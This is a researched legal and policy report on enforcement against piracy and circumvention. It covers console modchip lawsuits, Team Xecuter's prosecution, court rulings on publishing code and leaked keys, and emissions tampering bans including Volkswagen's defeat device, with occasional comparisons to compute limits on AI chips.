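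Comparing the two American companies suggests that technology mattered a good deal. The same federal statutes protected both, yet the Carmel Group estimated that 720,000 people were stealing EchoStar's service, about a third as many as were stealing DirecTV's. Preston says DirecTV had more piracy because its system was easier to hack, although DirecTV was also the larger company. The Carmel Group thought DirecTV's total could reach 3.3 million by 2006, so it evidently did not expect the lawsuits to solve the problem.

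Mercer said the lawsuits were meant to "put a chill on the market". One of the people DirecTV sued thought the company should spend the money on a better system instead. DirecTV was preparing cards that would be harder to hack while it was still suing buyers, so a later fall in piracy could have come from either measure.

The new cards and the lawsuits probably also reinforced each other. Lawsuits alone would have left a pirate's equipment working, but new cards made it useless, so he had to go back to a dealer for something that worked. If DirecTV had closed that dealer, or might seize its next customer list, he had more reason to give up and subscribe.

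## Cases against sellers of modchips and jailbreak tools

Game companies have mostly pursued the suppliers of modchips and jailbreak tools rather than the players who use them. Suppliers will sell to anyone, including an investigator, so a company can easily make a test purchase and obtain a working device, a receipt and the seller's own account of what the device is for. DirecTV seldom had such good evidence against the viewers it sued.

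### How Nintendo stopped one dealer

Ryan Daly ran Modded Hardware, an online shop in Michigan that sold modchips, modified Nintendo Switch consoles and the MIG Switch, a cartridge that plays game files, including pirated ones, on an unmodified console. Customers could also post him a console and get it back modified, often with pirated games installed, according to the complaint quoted by Gamewave. Nintendo contacted Daly in March 2024, and he agreed to stop. Nintendo says he kept selling and gave the reason that he was waiting to find a new lawyer. It sued him in federal court in Seattle that July. He raised 17 defences and argued them without a lawyer, according to TweakTown's *MIG Switch seller who took on Nintendo without a lawyer loses case*. In September 2025 he agreed to pay $2 million.

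Dealers who supply games as well as devices have good reason to settle. Statutory damages under section 1201 are capped at $2,500 per device, so reaching $2 million would take 800 devices. Ordinary copyright damages can reach $150,000 for each work copied, so 14 games would be enough. Cybernews' *Nintendo scores $4.5M win against Switch piracy kingpin* reports that in September 2026 the same court awarded Nintendo the full rate on 30 games, or $4.5 million, against James Williams, who ran websites offering pirated Switch games and never appeared in court.

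The injunction may be worth more to Nintendo than the $2 million judgment against Daly, which TweakTown doubts it will collect in full. *Nintendo wins $2m judgment, injunction against US seller of Switch hacking devices* (Sekiguchi, 2025) reports that the judge approved terms the two sides had submitted jointly. The terms permanently bar Daly from selling or promoting such devices and from giving other people instructions. They also bar him from using a hacked console himself, according to Nintendo Life's *Nintendo wins USD2 million lawsuit against MiG Switch distributor* (2025). If he starts selling the devices again, Nintendo can ask the judge to hold him in contempt, which is much quicker than proving a new case.

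Criminal investigators can also seize a dealer's stock before anyone is convicted. In August 2007, US customs agents searched more than 30 homes and businesses in 16 states in a single modchip investigation.

### Team Xecuter

Team Xecuter was a much bigger business than Daly's. It sold devices for Nintendo, Sony and Microsoft consoles from about June 2013 to August 2020, changing brands and websites to evade the companies, banks and police looking for it. More than a dozen people around the world worked for it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Members of Notorious Videogame Piracy Group “Team Xecuter” in Custody*. Developers found flaws in consoles and designed devices to exploit them, suppliers made the devices, and resellers distributed them.

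Team Xecuter made money from a flaw in the Nintendo Switch that hobbyists used in free software. The flaw was in the permanent start-up code of the console's Nvidia processor. Researchers published it in 2018, and Nintendo could not repair the consoles it had already sold because nobody can rewrite that code. Team Xecuter sold a small plug-in device with its own software, SX OS, and later a chip that customers could solder into newer consoles. It presented itself as helping people who wanted to write their own games. Prosecutors replied that most customers wanted pirated games, and that the group charged a licence fee to unlock the SX OS features that played them. The fee also made it easier to prove the profit motive that a criminal case under section 1201 requires.

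In 2020 a federal grand jury in Seattle indicted three men as leaders of Team Xecuter: Max Louarn of France, Yuanning Chen of China and Gary Bowser, a Canadian living in the Dominican Republic. Each faced 11 felony counts, including trafficking in circumvention devices and wire fraud. Wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison, four times the maximum for a first trafficking offence. Prosecutors can offer to drop such charges in exchange for a guilty plea.

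Dominican authorities deported Bowser to the United States after his arrest in September 2020. He pleaded guilty in October 2021 to one count of trafficking and one of conspiracy. TorrentFreak reports that prosecutors asked for five years, partly to warn others against continuing the group's work, and that his lawyers asked for 19 months, of which he had already served 16. In February 2022 Judge Robert Lasnik sentenced him to 40 months.

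Bowser also agreed to pay Nintendo $4.5 million in restitution. Prosecutors estimated that the group had cost game companies more than $65 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Public voice and principal salesperson for notorious videogame piracy group sentenced*. That estimate depends heavily on how many pirates would otherwise have paid for their games, and it does not measure the group's earnings. Nintendo had sued Bowser separately in April 2021, and he settled that case for a further $10 million.

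Bowser's share of the business seems to have been tiny. In court documents, he said the group paid him $1,000 a month (Thubron, *Nintendo says thank you after hacker Gary Bowser is given 40-month sentence*). At that rate, he would need more than 1,200 years to earn the $14.5 million he owes Nintendo. According to TweakTown, Nintendo takes part of his wages.

The Justice Department called Bowser a prominent leader, but his lawyers called him the least culpable of the three. Both sides agreed that he dealt with the public. He ran the websites, announced new products and answered customers' questions, which made him much easier to identify than an engineer who never spoke to a buyer. If his account of his pay is right, prosecutors won a prison sentence against someone the group could have replaced for $12,000 a year. The sentence could still deter people from taking such jobs, though it would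 do less to deter whoever kept the profits.

### Defendants beyond extradition

When the court sentenced Bowser, neither Louarn nor Chen was in American custody. Police in Tanzania had arrested Louarn in 2020, at about the same time as Bowser, and the United States had said it would seek his extradition. Nintendo Wire, citing an interview Louarn gave to *Le Monde*, reports that a court in Dar es Salaam found the arrest illegal and released him, and that he flew back to France by private plane on a roundabout route to avoid the FBI.

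By June 2022 Louarn was living in Avignon. He denied any involvement with Team Xecuter and said that Bowser had made false admissions to escape a life sentence. No court has tried the charges against Louarn. France does not extradite its own citizens to the United States, so he is unlikely to be tried there unless he leaves France.

He had reason to know that travelling was risky. After an arrest for piracy in 1993, he fled to Spain, and the following year he accepted an invitation to a party in the United States. The invitation was a trap, and 15 armed agents met him on arrival, according to Nintendo Life's *What do I care?* (2022). He pleaded guilty and stayed in prison until 1999. Sony won $5 million in damages from him over later piracy. Prosecutors named him in a new indictment 15 years after that, but if his denial is true, the earlier penalties may have deterred him.

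The United States also wanted another French hacker, Sébastien Raoult, in a case unrelated to consoles. Barlaman Today's *Hacker Sebastien Raoult extradited to France after two years* (2025) recounts that Moroccan authorities arrested him in 2022 at the FBI's request, held him for eight months and handed him over. An American judge sentenced him to three years. As French citizens, both he and Louarn were safe from extradition while in France, but Louarn was arrested in Tanzania, where a court released him.

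An indictment can still hurt a defendant who stays out of US custody. Nintendo Wire reports that Louarn's foreign bank and cryptocurrency accounts were frozen, and he risks another arrest whenever he travels abroad. Chen is even safer at home in Shenzhen, because China has no extradition treaty with the United States and its law forbids extraditing Chinese citizens. He faces almost no risk of punishment unless he leaves China or China prosecutes him. A Chinese engineer who sold patches for AI chips would have the same protection, and the Chinese government might want him to succeed.

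### The collapse of *United States v. Crippen*

Even a defendant who is easy to reach can avoid punishment if investigators mishandle the evidence. Matthew Crippen, a student in southern California, charged a fee to modify Xbox 360 consoles at home so that they would run copied discs. An investigator for the Entertainment Software Association, the video game industry's trade body, posed as a customer, paid him $60 and secretly filmed him at work. Federal prosecutors charged Crippen with two counts of circumvention, which together carried up to ten years in prison.

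The trial opened in Los Angeles at the end of November 2010 and lasted only days. Judge Philip Gutierrez criticized the prosecutors at length, in part because the secret filming might itself have broken California's privacy law. The investigator then testified that Crippen had put a pirated game into the console to check that the modification worked. The government had to prove that Crippen acted wilfully, and this testimony made it hard for him to claim that he thought the modification had another purpose. But the investigator had not mentioned the game in his reports, and the prosecutors had not told the defence about it, so they dropped the case.

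Their decision did not change the law. No jury found that modifying an Xbox was legal, and the government could have used better evidence to bring the same charge against someone else. The case suggests why prosecutors prefer larger targets such as Team Xecuter, whose indictment covered seven years of sales. Bringing two counts against a student who charged $60 required an undercover operation, expert witnesses and a federal trial, and even a conviction would have removed only one of many people offering the same service.

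### Proportionality in European law

*Nintendo v. PC Box*, decided by the EU's Court of Justice in January 2014, concerned whether the lock itself deserved protection. PC Box, an Italian company, sold devices that let Nintendo's Wii and DS consoles run software Nintendo had not approved. Nintendo put an encrypted code on each game, and the consoles would not play anything without it. This blocked pirated copies, but also stopped people from playing music and films or running independent developers' programs on the consoles. PC Box argued that Nintendo's real aim was to keep out this lawful competition.

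A Milan court asked the Court of Justice how to apply the EU's 2001 copyright directive, which bans devices that are promoted for circumvention or have little other commercial purpose. The judges agreed with Nintendo that the law could protect a lock built partly into the game and partly into the console. But they said the protection must be proportionate, preventing unauthorized copying without blocking more lawful activity than necessary.

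The national court therefore had to consider whether Nintendo could have used another lock that protected its games about as well but interfered less with other people's lawful activities, taking account of cost and practicality. It also had to look at what buyers did with PC Box's devices and how often they used them for piracy. A dealer could win if most customers used the device to run home-made software, even if some pirated games.

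American courts applying section 1201 do not usually ask whether a less restrictive lock was available. The European test does, which seems like a serious obstacle for console makers, but it has not been one so far in the cases against modchip dealers described here. The Milan court ruled for Nintendo in 2015. It is hard for a dealer to show that customers mainly want home-made software if his own website points them to pirated games. Australia's highest court was more generous to a seller than the American or European courts when it cleared a man in 2005 who had sold PlayStation modchips.

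On 2 September 2026, the District Court of The Hague ruled against a seller who offered MIG Switch cartridges and "dumpers", which copy genuine cartridges, on three websites. One of his sites linked to another where customers could download more than 400 pirated Switch games, according to *Nintendo wint rechtszaak tegen aanbieder piraterij-hardware* (Rik, 2026). Sellers often present the two devices as a way to back up games the buyer already owns. The court found that the devices' primary purpose was circumvention and closely followed the Court of Justice's reasoning, according to the Nintendo press release in GamesRadar+'s *Nintendo wins legal battle against Mig Switch cards in the Netherlands*.

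The judges ordered the seller to stop, with a penalty of €10,000 for each day he disobeyed, up to €500,000. He would reach that limit after 50 days of disobedience, and Nintendo would then have to return to court for anything more. The judgment does not ban the MIG Switch throughout the EU. Infobae's *Nintendo gana una batalla legal en Europa contra los dispositivos* (2026) points out that courts in other member states may reach their own view of a device's main purpose.

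### Whether the devices stayed on sale

The Dutch seller was a dropshipper. He took orders on his websites and had the goods sent straight to customers from Asia, mostly from China, so he needed no warehouse. If a court shuts down a shop like this, the factory loses only one of its outlets, and a new dealer can open another without buying any stock. Daly's settlement in 2025 clearly did not cut off the supply of MIG devices, since Nintendo was in court a year later over the same product.

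Team Xecuter's designs also remained available after its business ended. Within about a year of the arrests, sellers were offering copies of its solder-in Switch chip under the name HWFLY. In 2023 hobbyists released free software that turned a general-purpose microcontroller costing a few dollars into a Switch modchip.

Nintendo also won a Dutch case in 2010 against sellers of R4 cartridges, the DS handheld's equivalent of the MIG Switch, and won other cases around the world. In 2026, GamesRadar+ still found similar cartridges "trivially easy to get hold of", even on Amazon.

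The easy availability of these devices after 16 years is weaker evidence that the lawsuits failed than it seems. Nintendo no longer makes the DS, so it loses little if people pirate DS games now and has little reason to sue. A console maker needs protection mainly while it is selling the console and new games. During those years, lawsuits may keep modchips out of ordinary shops and away from buyers who would not trust an unknown foreign website. Nobody measured the number of such buyers in these cases.

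In addition to going to court, Nintendo seems to have disabled consoles belonging to people who used MIG cartridges, according to GamesRadar+. If so, it can punish users without learning their names or proving anything to a judge, and buyers who know this have to weigh a cheap cartridge against the price of a new console.

### Jailbreaking a phone and selling the tool

In 2010, the Librarian of Congress granted an exemption that lets smartphone owners *jailbreak* their phones, or remove the restrictions that block unapproved software. The Copyright Office reasoned that an owner who alters the phone's software to run a lawful program is probably making fair use of it, and that Apple's interest in approving every program had more to do with its business model than with copyright. Console owners asked for a similar exemption in 2012 but did not get one, because the Office concluded that modifying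 consoles was closely associated with piracy.

Exempting the owner but not the seller of the tool makes some sense, because an exemption can depend on what the owner intends to do with the phone, while the tool also works for someone who wants to install pirated apps. However, few owners can find a flaw in an iPhone themselves, so they depend on developers who may be breaking the law by helping them. A developer might invoke the exemption for reverse engineering, but would have to argue this in court after Apple had sued.

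In *Apple v. Corellium*, the defendant could afford to contest the case. Corellium, a Florida start-up, sold access to virtual iPhones, which are copies of iOS, Apple's phone software, running on a server. A security researcher could pause one, examine its memory and test an attack without owning a phone. Apple discussed buying the company in 2018 but sued it in August 2019, claiming that it had infringed the copyright in iOS and was trafficking in tools to bypass the checks that keep iOS on Apple's own hardware.

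In December 2020 Judge Rodney Smith ruled that Corellium's copying was fair use, because its product helped researchers find security flaws and let them do things that an ordinary iPhone does not. He did not accept fair use as a defense to the trafficking claim, which he left for trial. Under this ruling, a company could be entitled to copy a program and still be liable for selling a tool for accessing it. Apple and Corellium settled the trafficking claim in August 2021, shortly before trial. Apple appealed the copyright ruling, and in 2023 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the finding of fair use for iOS itself but sent some narrower claims back to the trial court. The companies settled those claims at the end of that year.

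Corellium stayed in business through four years of litigation but never obtained a ruling on whether section 1201 allowed it to sell its product. The next company with a similar tool would have to take the same risk, and might find it harder to raise the money. The developers of Yuzu, a program that let people play Switch games on a computer, had a much shorter legal fight with Nintendo. They paid $2.4 million and closed the project, Infobae reports.

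## Why courts could not suppress published keys and code

When Yuzu's developers settled with Nintendo in March 2024, other people whom the settlement did not cover already had the program's source code, and versions under new names appeared within weeks. Customs agents can seize a modchip dealer's stock, but once someone publishes a program or a decryption key, every reader can make more copies.

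American courts first had to decide whether the government may forbid publication at all, because the First Amendment protects speech. Programmers write *source code*, text that trained people can read, and another program turns it into *object code*, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Source code can therefore both teach a reader how a method works and let a computer carry it out. The government needs a strong reason to ban code if judges see it mainly as text, but if they see it mainly as a tool, banning it is much like banning lock picks.

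### Three rulings on code as speech

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he wrote Snuffle, an encryption program whose source code fills fewer than four printed pages. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. Officials replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to "export" the code. At first, they said the same about his academic paper on it. He sued in 1995. The Commerce Department later took over the controls, and its rules counted posting code on the internet as export. People could print encryption code in a book without a licence but needed one to publish the same code on a floppy disk.

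In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code differs from a recipe because it can control a computer directly. Fletcher replied that source code can't run until someone converts it, and that speech does not lose its protection just because it has a function.

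Fletcher therefore treated the licensing rules as a *prior restraint*, a requirement to get official permission before publishing. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, whatever the government's purpose, unless strict procedures limit the official's power. The licensing rules let officials refuse a licence whenever they thought publication might conflict with national security or foreign policy. Officials had to decide within 90 days unless they referred the application to the President, and the applicant could not appeal to a court. Fletcher noted that the government had not claimed that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger national security, which might have justified a restraint. She took no position on object code.

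Her opinion is no longer precedent. According to Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, the court withdrew it so that 11 judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before they did. Bernstein (2003) says in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* that the trial judge eventually dismissed his case after a government lawyer promised not to enforce several parts of the new rules.

The next major case was about DVDs. Film studios protected their discs with the Content Scramble System (CSS) and gave its keys to DVD player makers that agreed to keep them secret. In September 1999, Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two people he met online extracted the keys from a licensed software player. He then wrote DeCSS, a program that turned a protected film into an ordinary computer file. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted DeCSS that November with an article about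 it. He said that leaving out the code would have been like printing a story about a picture without the picture. Eight studios sued him under section 1201's trafficking ban.

In the Second Circuit's *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), Judge Jon Newman agreed that code is speech but gave more weight to its function than Fletcher had. Unlike a recipe, which a cook must understand and decide to follow, DeCSS could decrypt a film after one click by someone who understood none of the code. Newman reasoned that the statute banned DeCSS for what it made a computer do, regardless of the ideas it expressed, so the ban was *content-neutral*. He therefore applied *intermediate scrutiny*, which requires a law to serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing expression, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. If he had found that the ban targeted the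 code's ideas, the government would have had to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means.

Newman upheld the ban because protecting films from unauthorized access was a substantial interest, and Corley had not suggested any way to prevent worldwide distribution while restricting his speech less.

Corley had taken DeCSS down after a preliminary order in January 2000, but he kept linking to other sites that offered it, calling this "electronic civil disobedience". The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, worried that a broad ban would make website owners afraid to link to anything. He therefore required clear and convincing evidence that the people responsible for a link:

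- knew that the program was on the other site;
- knew that it was illegal to offer;
- created or kept the link in order to spread it.

Newman upheld the ban on Corley's links without deciding whether the Constitution requires such a demanding test. Corley's lawyers compared a link to a newspaper printing the address of a shop that sells obscene books. Newman answered that a court can act against the shop before it sells many books, while anyone in the world can follow a link immediately.

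The D.C. Circuit's *Green v. United States Department of Justice* (2024) ended a broader challenge to section 1201. Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, wanted to research security flaws and sell a book about circumvention. Andrew Huang, an inventor, wanted to sell a device for saving and editing protected video streams. In 2022 the court had applied intermediate scrutiny to Huang's plan and found that the law easily passed, because his device would defeat nearly every protection on digital video. It also held that selling Green's book would not violate the trafficking ban. An American researcher can therefore probably explain a flaw in print, but takes a greater legal risk by releasing a program that exploits it.

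Green and Huang then dropped the claims about their own plans and asked the court to strike down the bans for everyone. Judge Cornelia Pillard refused. She regarded breaking a lock and selling tools to break it as conduct rather than speech, since someone who breaks the lock on a smart alarm clock to repair the clock is not expressing anything. To invalidate the whole law, Green and Huang had to show that it was unconstitutional in a disproportionate number of situations, and Pillard found that they had not plausibly identified any.

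They also argued, as Bernstein had, that people should not need an official's permission to speak, in this case an exemption from the Librarian of Congress. Pillard rejected this argument because people break digital locks for many reasons unrelated to speech, but she left open the possibility that someone with a specific project could win.

### What happened to the information

Corley's site was one of hundreds that had posted DeCSS by the end of 1999. The studios sent warning letters to many of them, but some refused to remove it. Kaplan knew DeCSS was widely available when he issued the permanent injunction in August 2000, and hoped his decision would warn others. More than a year later, the Second Circuit noted that people could still easily find it online. Protesters had printed the code on T-shirts and rewritten it as haiku. In 2004 a California appeal court overturned an order against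 Andrew Bunner, who had also posted DeCSS. The film industry had claimed the program revealed its trade secrets, but by then so many people had seen them that they were probably no longer secret.

Norwegian prosecutors charged Johansen at the request of two industry groups, according to EFF's *Norway v. Johansen case*, and he faced up to two years in prison. *Court of Appeal Decision in Norwegian DVD Case* (Rieber-Mohn, 2004) explains that they charged him under a law that forbids breaking a security measure to get unlawful access to data. Johansen was acquitted in January 2003. The prosecutors appealed, seeking a 90-day suspended sentence, a fine and his computer equipment, but lost again that December. According to CBS News' *DVD Hacker Hero Acquitted Again*, the appeal judge said Johansen could freely copy DVDs he had bought.

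The appeal court also considered whether Johansen had helped other people commit crimes by publishing DeCSS. Prosecutors had not proved that anyone else had used it to copy unlawfully acquired films. According to IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law, the court held that possible misuse was not enough to convict him when the program also had a lawful use. The prosecutors did not appeal to Norway's Supreme Court. The acquittal probably had little effect on the spread of DeCSS. People had been copying the program for more than three years, and a conviction would not have removed their copies.

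The key for the next generation of discs was even easier to copy. Film and technology companies protected HD DVD and Blu-ray films with the Advanced Access Content System (AACS). In February 2007 a member of an internet forum published a 32-character key that worked on the discs then on sale. The organization that licensed AACS sent takedown notices to websites in April. On 1 May the news site Digg began deleting posts that contained the key, though no court had ordered it to. Users posted the key faster than Digg could delete it, and Digg's founder gave up that night. A Google search for the key found about 9,400 pages on the afternoon of 1 May, nearly 300,000 the next morning and almost 700,000 by the end of the week. Search counts are unreliable and include duplicates, but the takedown notices clearly drew attention to the key.

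A PlayStation 3 accepts software that Sony has marked with a secret number called a *signing key*. George Hotz, a 21-year-old hacker in New Jersey, published such a key in January 2011, and Sony sued him within days in *Sony v. Hotz*. On 27 January, Judge Susan Illston ordered him to stop distributing his work and hand over his computer equipment. In February, a Sony marketing account on Twitter accidentally reposted the key after a user sent it to the account. Hotz settled at the end of March, accepting a permanent injunction without admitting wrongdoing, but the key remained public.

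### Orders bind people, but devices share secrets

An American injunction binds the defendant and anyone who knowingly helps the defendant disobey it. Corley and Hotz had to stop publishing, but the injunctions did not bind a stranger who had saved a copy. To stop that stranger, the plaintiff had to identify him and file a new lawsuit in a court with power over him. Because copying a key takes seconds, others could copy it during the months a lawsuit takes.

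Even if every website had obeyed orders to remove the keys, anyone who had saved them could still have unlocked the millions of DVDs already sold. When many devices or discs rely on the same secret, removing it from the internet does not make the restriction harder to break for people who already have it.

Replaceable keys can limit the damage. AACS was designed so that new discs could stop accepting a leaked key, although old discs would remain open. If the licensing body replaces a key every 90 days and hackers take 60 days to find each new one, the restriction protects new releases about two-thirds of the time. The law could lengthen the search by discouraging some of the few people able to find the next key. But hackers found one replacement key about a week before discs using it went on sale on 22 May 2007, so that key gave new films no protection.

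Sony also released a PlayStation update in March 2011 that used different keys. Owners who wanted to keep running unapproved software could skip it, but they gave up online play and some new games. In October 2012 hackers published keys that undid much of the update's protection.

A leak does even less damage when each device has its own key, as in the location checks for AI chips. The operator of the server that runs those checks can also reject a key that has appeared online. DVD players never contacted a server, so the studios had no similar way to reject leaked keys.

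However, a chip maker may use one signing key to approve firmware for every chip of a given model. If that key leaked, anyone could approve firmware without the computing limit, much as Hotz's readers could approve PlayStation software. The chip maker could issue an update that rejected the leaked key, but an owner who wanted to escape the limit would have good reason not to install it.

### Products that stayed off the market

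Courts were more successful at keeping circumvention tools out of ordinary commercial products. 321 Studios sold DVD X Copy, which let people copy protected DVDs without any technical knowledge. Judge Illston, who later heard the Hotz case, ordered the company to stop in February 2004, and it closed that August. In 2009 Judge Marilyn Patel, who had ruled for Bernstein at trial, blocked RealNetworks from selling RealDVD, a program that saved films to a hard drive. RealNetworks paid the studios $4.5 million to settle. Unlike 321 Studios, it had signed a CSS licence that limited what it could build, so the studios had a contract claim as well as one under section 1201.

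The threat of a lawsuit affected free software too. Ubuntu, a popular version of the Linux operating system, leaves out the code for decrypting DVDs, so users have to install it themselves. In September 2010 someone published the master key for the system that protects video travelling from a player to a screen. Intel, which had developed the system, said it would take legal action against companies that used the key in products. Huang's device, which would have bypassed the same system, was still a proposal when the D.C. Circuit ruled against him in 2022.

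Keeping these products out of shops probably stopped some casual copying, but it could do little about organized film piracy. One skilled person can decrypt a film and share the file with millions of people, who never have to break the encryption themselves. With AI chips, someone has to remove the limit from each chip, so every owner needs a working tool. Keeping such tools off the market could therefore matter more for chips than it did for films. But their absence would be a much smaller obstacle for an owner with thousands of chips, who could hire engineers to build a tool from published information.

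## Bans on tampering with emissions controls, odometers, tachographs and meters

A *tampering ban* makes it illegal to alter a regulated device, whether or not the device contains anything copyrighted. These bans usually protect a limit or measurement that other people rely on. For example, neighbours breathe a truck's exhaust, and the price of a used car depends on its odometer. The bans therefore often bind the device's owner. The manufacturer's consent doesn't make tampering lawful, whereas a copyright owner's consent can make circumvention lawful under section 1201. Such a ban could protect a limit on an AI chip's computing even though the chip's output is not a copyrighted work. But owners can tamper in private, so legislators usually combine the ban with inspections.

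### The Clean Air Act's two bans

The Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution, has separate bans on tampering and on the tools for it, much as section 1201 does. The first forbids anyone to knowingly remove a vehicle's emissions controls or stop them working. The second forbids anyone to make, sell or install a part if "a principal effect" of the part is to defeat those controls and the person knows, or should know, that buyers will use it that way. Regulators call such a part a *defeat device*.

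Proving that a seller "should know" is easier than proving the knowledge or belief that the British phone statute requires. Many American dealers marked their products for off-road use only, according to The Drive, but the label does little to protect a dealer who should know that his customers drive on public roads.

In 1970 Congress prohibited manufacturers and dealers from removing controls after a sale, and in 1977 it added repair shops and fleet operators. It did not extend the ban to private owners or prohibit the sale of defeat devices until 1990. Congress also allowed owners to disconnect a control to fix it or to reach another part, as long as the control works properly afterwards, and they need not buy the manufacturer's own parts. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which administers the Act, can exempt new vehicles for research or national security, so the government can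 exempt itself here too.

The U.S. Code sets a maximum civil penalty of $25,000 per vehicle for a manufacturer or dealer that removes emissions controls. The maximum is $2,500 per vehicle for anyone else who removes them and $2,500 per part for a seller of defeat devices. By 2020, inflation adjustments had raised these maximums to $48,192 and $4,819.

### EPA's count of tampered pickups

A modern diesel pickup has a filter that traps soot, and most recent models also have a catalyst that uses diesel exhaust fluid to break down nitrogen oxides. Some owners remove this equipment to get more power or better fuel economy, and others to avoid the cost of maintaining it. An *onboard diagnostic system* monitors the equipment and turns on a warning light if it fails, so an owner who removes it also needs a "delete tune", software that reprograms the engine and keeps the light off.

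EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) used evidence from the agency's investigations to estimate how many owners had tampered with their trucks' emissions controls between 2009 and 2019. Investigators identified 57 lines of delete tunes. They had sales figures from manufacturers for 18 and from distributors for another 27, and left out the other 12 for lack of data. Most tunes work on only one truck at a time, because the buyer has to enter the truck's identification number, so the investigators counted each sale as one truck, for a total of 352,109.

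Because distributors' records missed sales made through other shops, EPA assumed that they captured 25%, 50% or 75% of a product's sales, depending on how many other distributors offered it, and scaled the figures up. This raised the total to 557,478, or about 15% of the diesel pickups in this weight class from model year 2003 or later. Confirmed sales alone come to 9% of those pickups.

More than a third of the larger figure therefore rests on a rough judgement about missing sales. The 9% figure depends on fewer assumptions. EPA also warned that it was describing its own caseload, not estimating how common tampering was nationally. The count leaves out a dozen products and every truck whose owner disabled only some of the controls, but it includes tunes that buyers never installed and trucks since scrapped.

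EPA estimated the pollution by multiplying the number of trucks by the miles each had left to run and the extra emissions per mile. Laboratory tests had found that trucks with all their controls removed emitted 30 to 300 times as much nitrogen oxide as before. The 557,478 trucks would emit more than 570,000 extra tons over their lifetimes, about as much as 9 million additional legal pickups. About half of the owners had tampered with trucks no more than three years old, so worn-out equipment was probably not their main reason.

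### Penalties for sellers, and the change of policy in 2026

The EPA has concentrated on companies that make, sell or install defeat devices. From fiscal year 2020 to 2023, it completed 189 cases, with more than $61 million in penalties, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026). Only 17 of the cases were criminal, and they led to a total of 54 months of prison time, about three months per case.

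Some sellers paid little compared with the size of their business. Aaron Rudolf's company, Rudy's Performance Parts, made and sold more than 250,000 products designed to bypass emissions controls. In 2024 the company and Rudolf agreed to pay $10 million in criminal fines and civil penalties, about $40 per product. Jonathan Achtemeier remotely disabled trucks' monitoring software for up to $4,500 a truck. His business took in $4.3 million in two years, according to *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern* (Reichley, 2026). A judge sentenced him to four months in prison and fined him $25,000, less than 1% of that revenue.

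Prosecutors in such cases relied on another part of the Act, which makes it a crime to tamper with a required "monitoring device or method". They argued that a truck's onboard diagnostic system was such a device. In January 2026 the Justice Department said it would no longer bring these charges. Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, argued in a memo that the violations could only be civil offences, although career prosecutors and EPA lawyers had concluded otherwise, according to CBS News. The department then began dropping pending cases, and had dropped more than a dozen by mid-February.

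Sellers who had already been punished also benefited. In March 2026 a federal court ended Rudy's probation and cancelled its unpaid criminal fines, according to Sidley (2026), the law firm that represented it. On 3 July President Trump pardoned nine people convicted in emissions cases, including Rudolf and Achtemeier. Jalopnik's *President Trump Pardons 9 More Diesel Tuners* notes that they were professionals who removed emissions controls or sold the parts to do it, although Trump described them as people punished for fixing their cars.

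Civil enforcement remains legally possible, and the Justice Department said in January that it would continue. The presidential memorandum of 29 June, *Lowering the Cost of Living by Promoting the Freedom to Fix*, is narrower than its publicity suggested. It tells EPA to consider giving low priority to civil cases against people who try in good faith to return their own vehicles to their original configuration. EPA's *Freedom to Fix* page confirms that owners of farm and other off-road diesel equipment may temporarily disable emissions controls for repairs, as the law already allowed. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Freedom to Fix* (2026) concludes that EPA's basic policy has not changed.

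A dealer who sells delete tunes still risks civil penalties and, in many states, prosecution under state law. A later administration could revive federal criminal charges, because prosecutors have five years to bring them. But National Law Review notes that staff cuts and fewer referrals from EPA may already have reduced the number of civil cases in court. The chance of punishment has fallen sharply even though Congress has not changed the bans.

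EPA has also proposed to weaken a technical restriction. Heavy diesel trucks now lose power or speed if the driver lets the exhaust fluid run out. In July 2026, the agency proposed to end these slowdowns. NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), which seven other environmental groups joined, argues that the slowdowns are the main way to keep the controls working. The groups calculate that if 2% of heavy road vehicles ran without fluid, they would emit an extra 2.4 million to 4.3 million tons of nitrogen oxides from 2027 to 2055. The 2% is an assumption rather than a forecast. If EPA adopts the proposal, a driver who doesn't want to buy the fluid will no longer need a delete tune to keep the truck at full power.

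### How Volkswagen deceived the test

Volkswagen built its defeat device into new cars. In an official emissions test, the car's driven wheels turn on rollers while the steering wheel stays almost still, and a technician follows a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected this pattern from signals including steering position, speed and air pressure. It ran the emissions controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road.

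Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the problem without looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had hired them to measure diesel cars' emissions in ordinary driving. They put portable analysers in three cars and drove one, a Volkswagen Passat, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. In 2014 they reported that the Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Jetta 15 to 35 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

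The report did not explain the cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulators found that emissions were still too high. After more than a year of questions, Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, but only after EPA and California made it clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

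The software was in about 590,000 cars in the United States and 11 million worldwide. In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion in the United States, mostly on buying back cars and compensating their owners. The next year it pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. The scandal eventually cost it more than €30 billion worldwide.

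American courts imprisoned two Volkswagen employees. James Liang, an engineer, received 40 months. Oliver Schmidt, who had dealt with American regulators for the company, received seven years. FBI agents had arrested him in Miami at the end of a holiday. Prosecutors also indicted the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, but he was in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States. A German court began trying him in 2024 but soon halted the trial because of his health. He denied wrongdoing. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four other former managers and engineers and sentenced two to prison.

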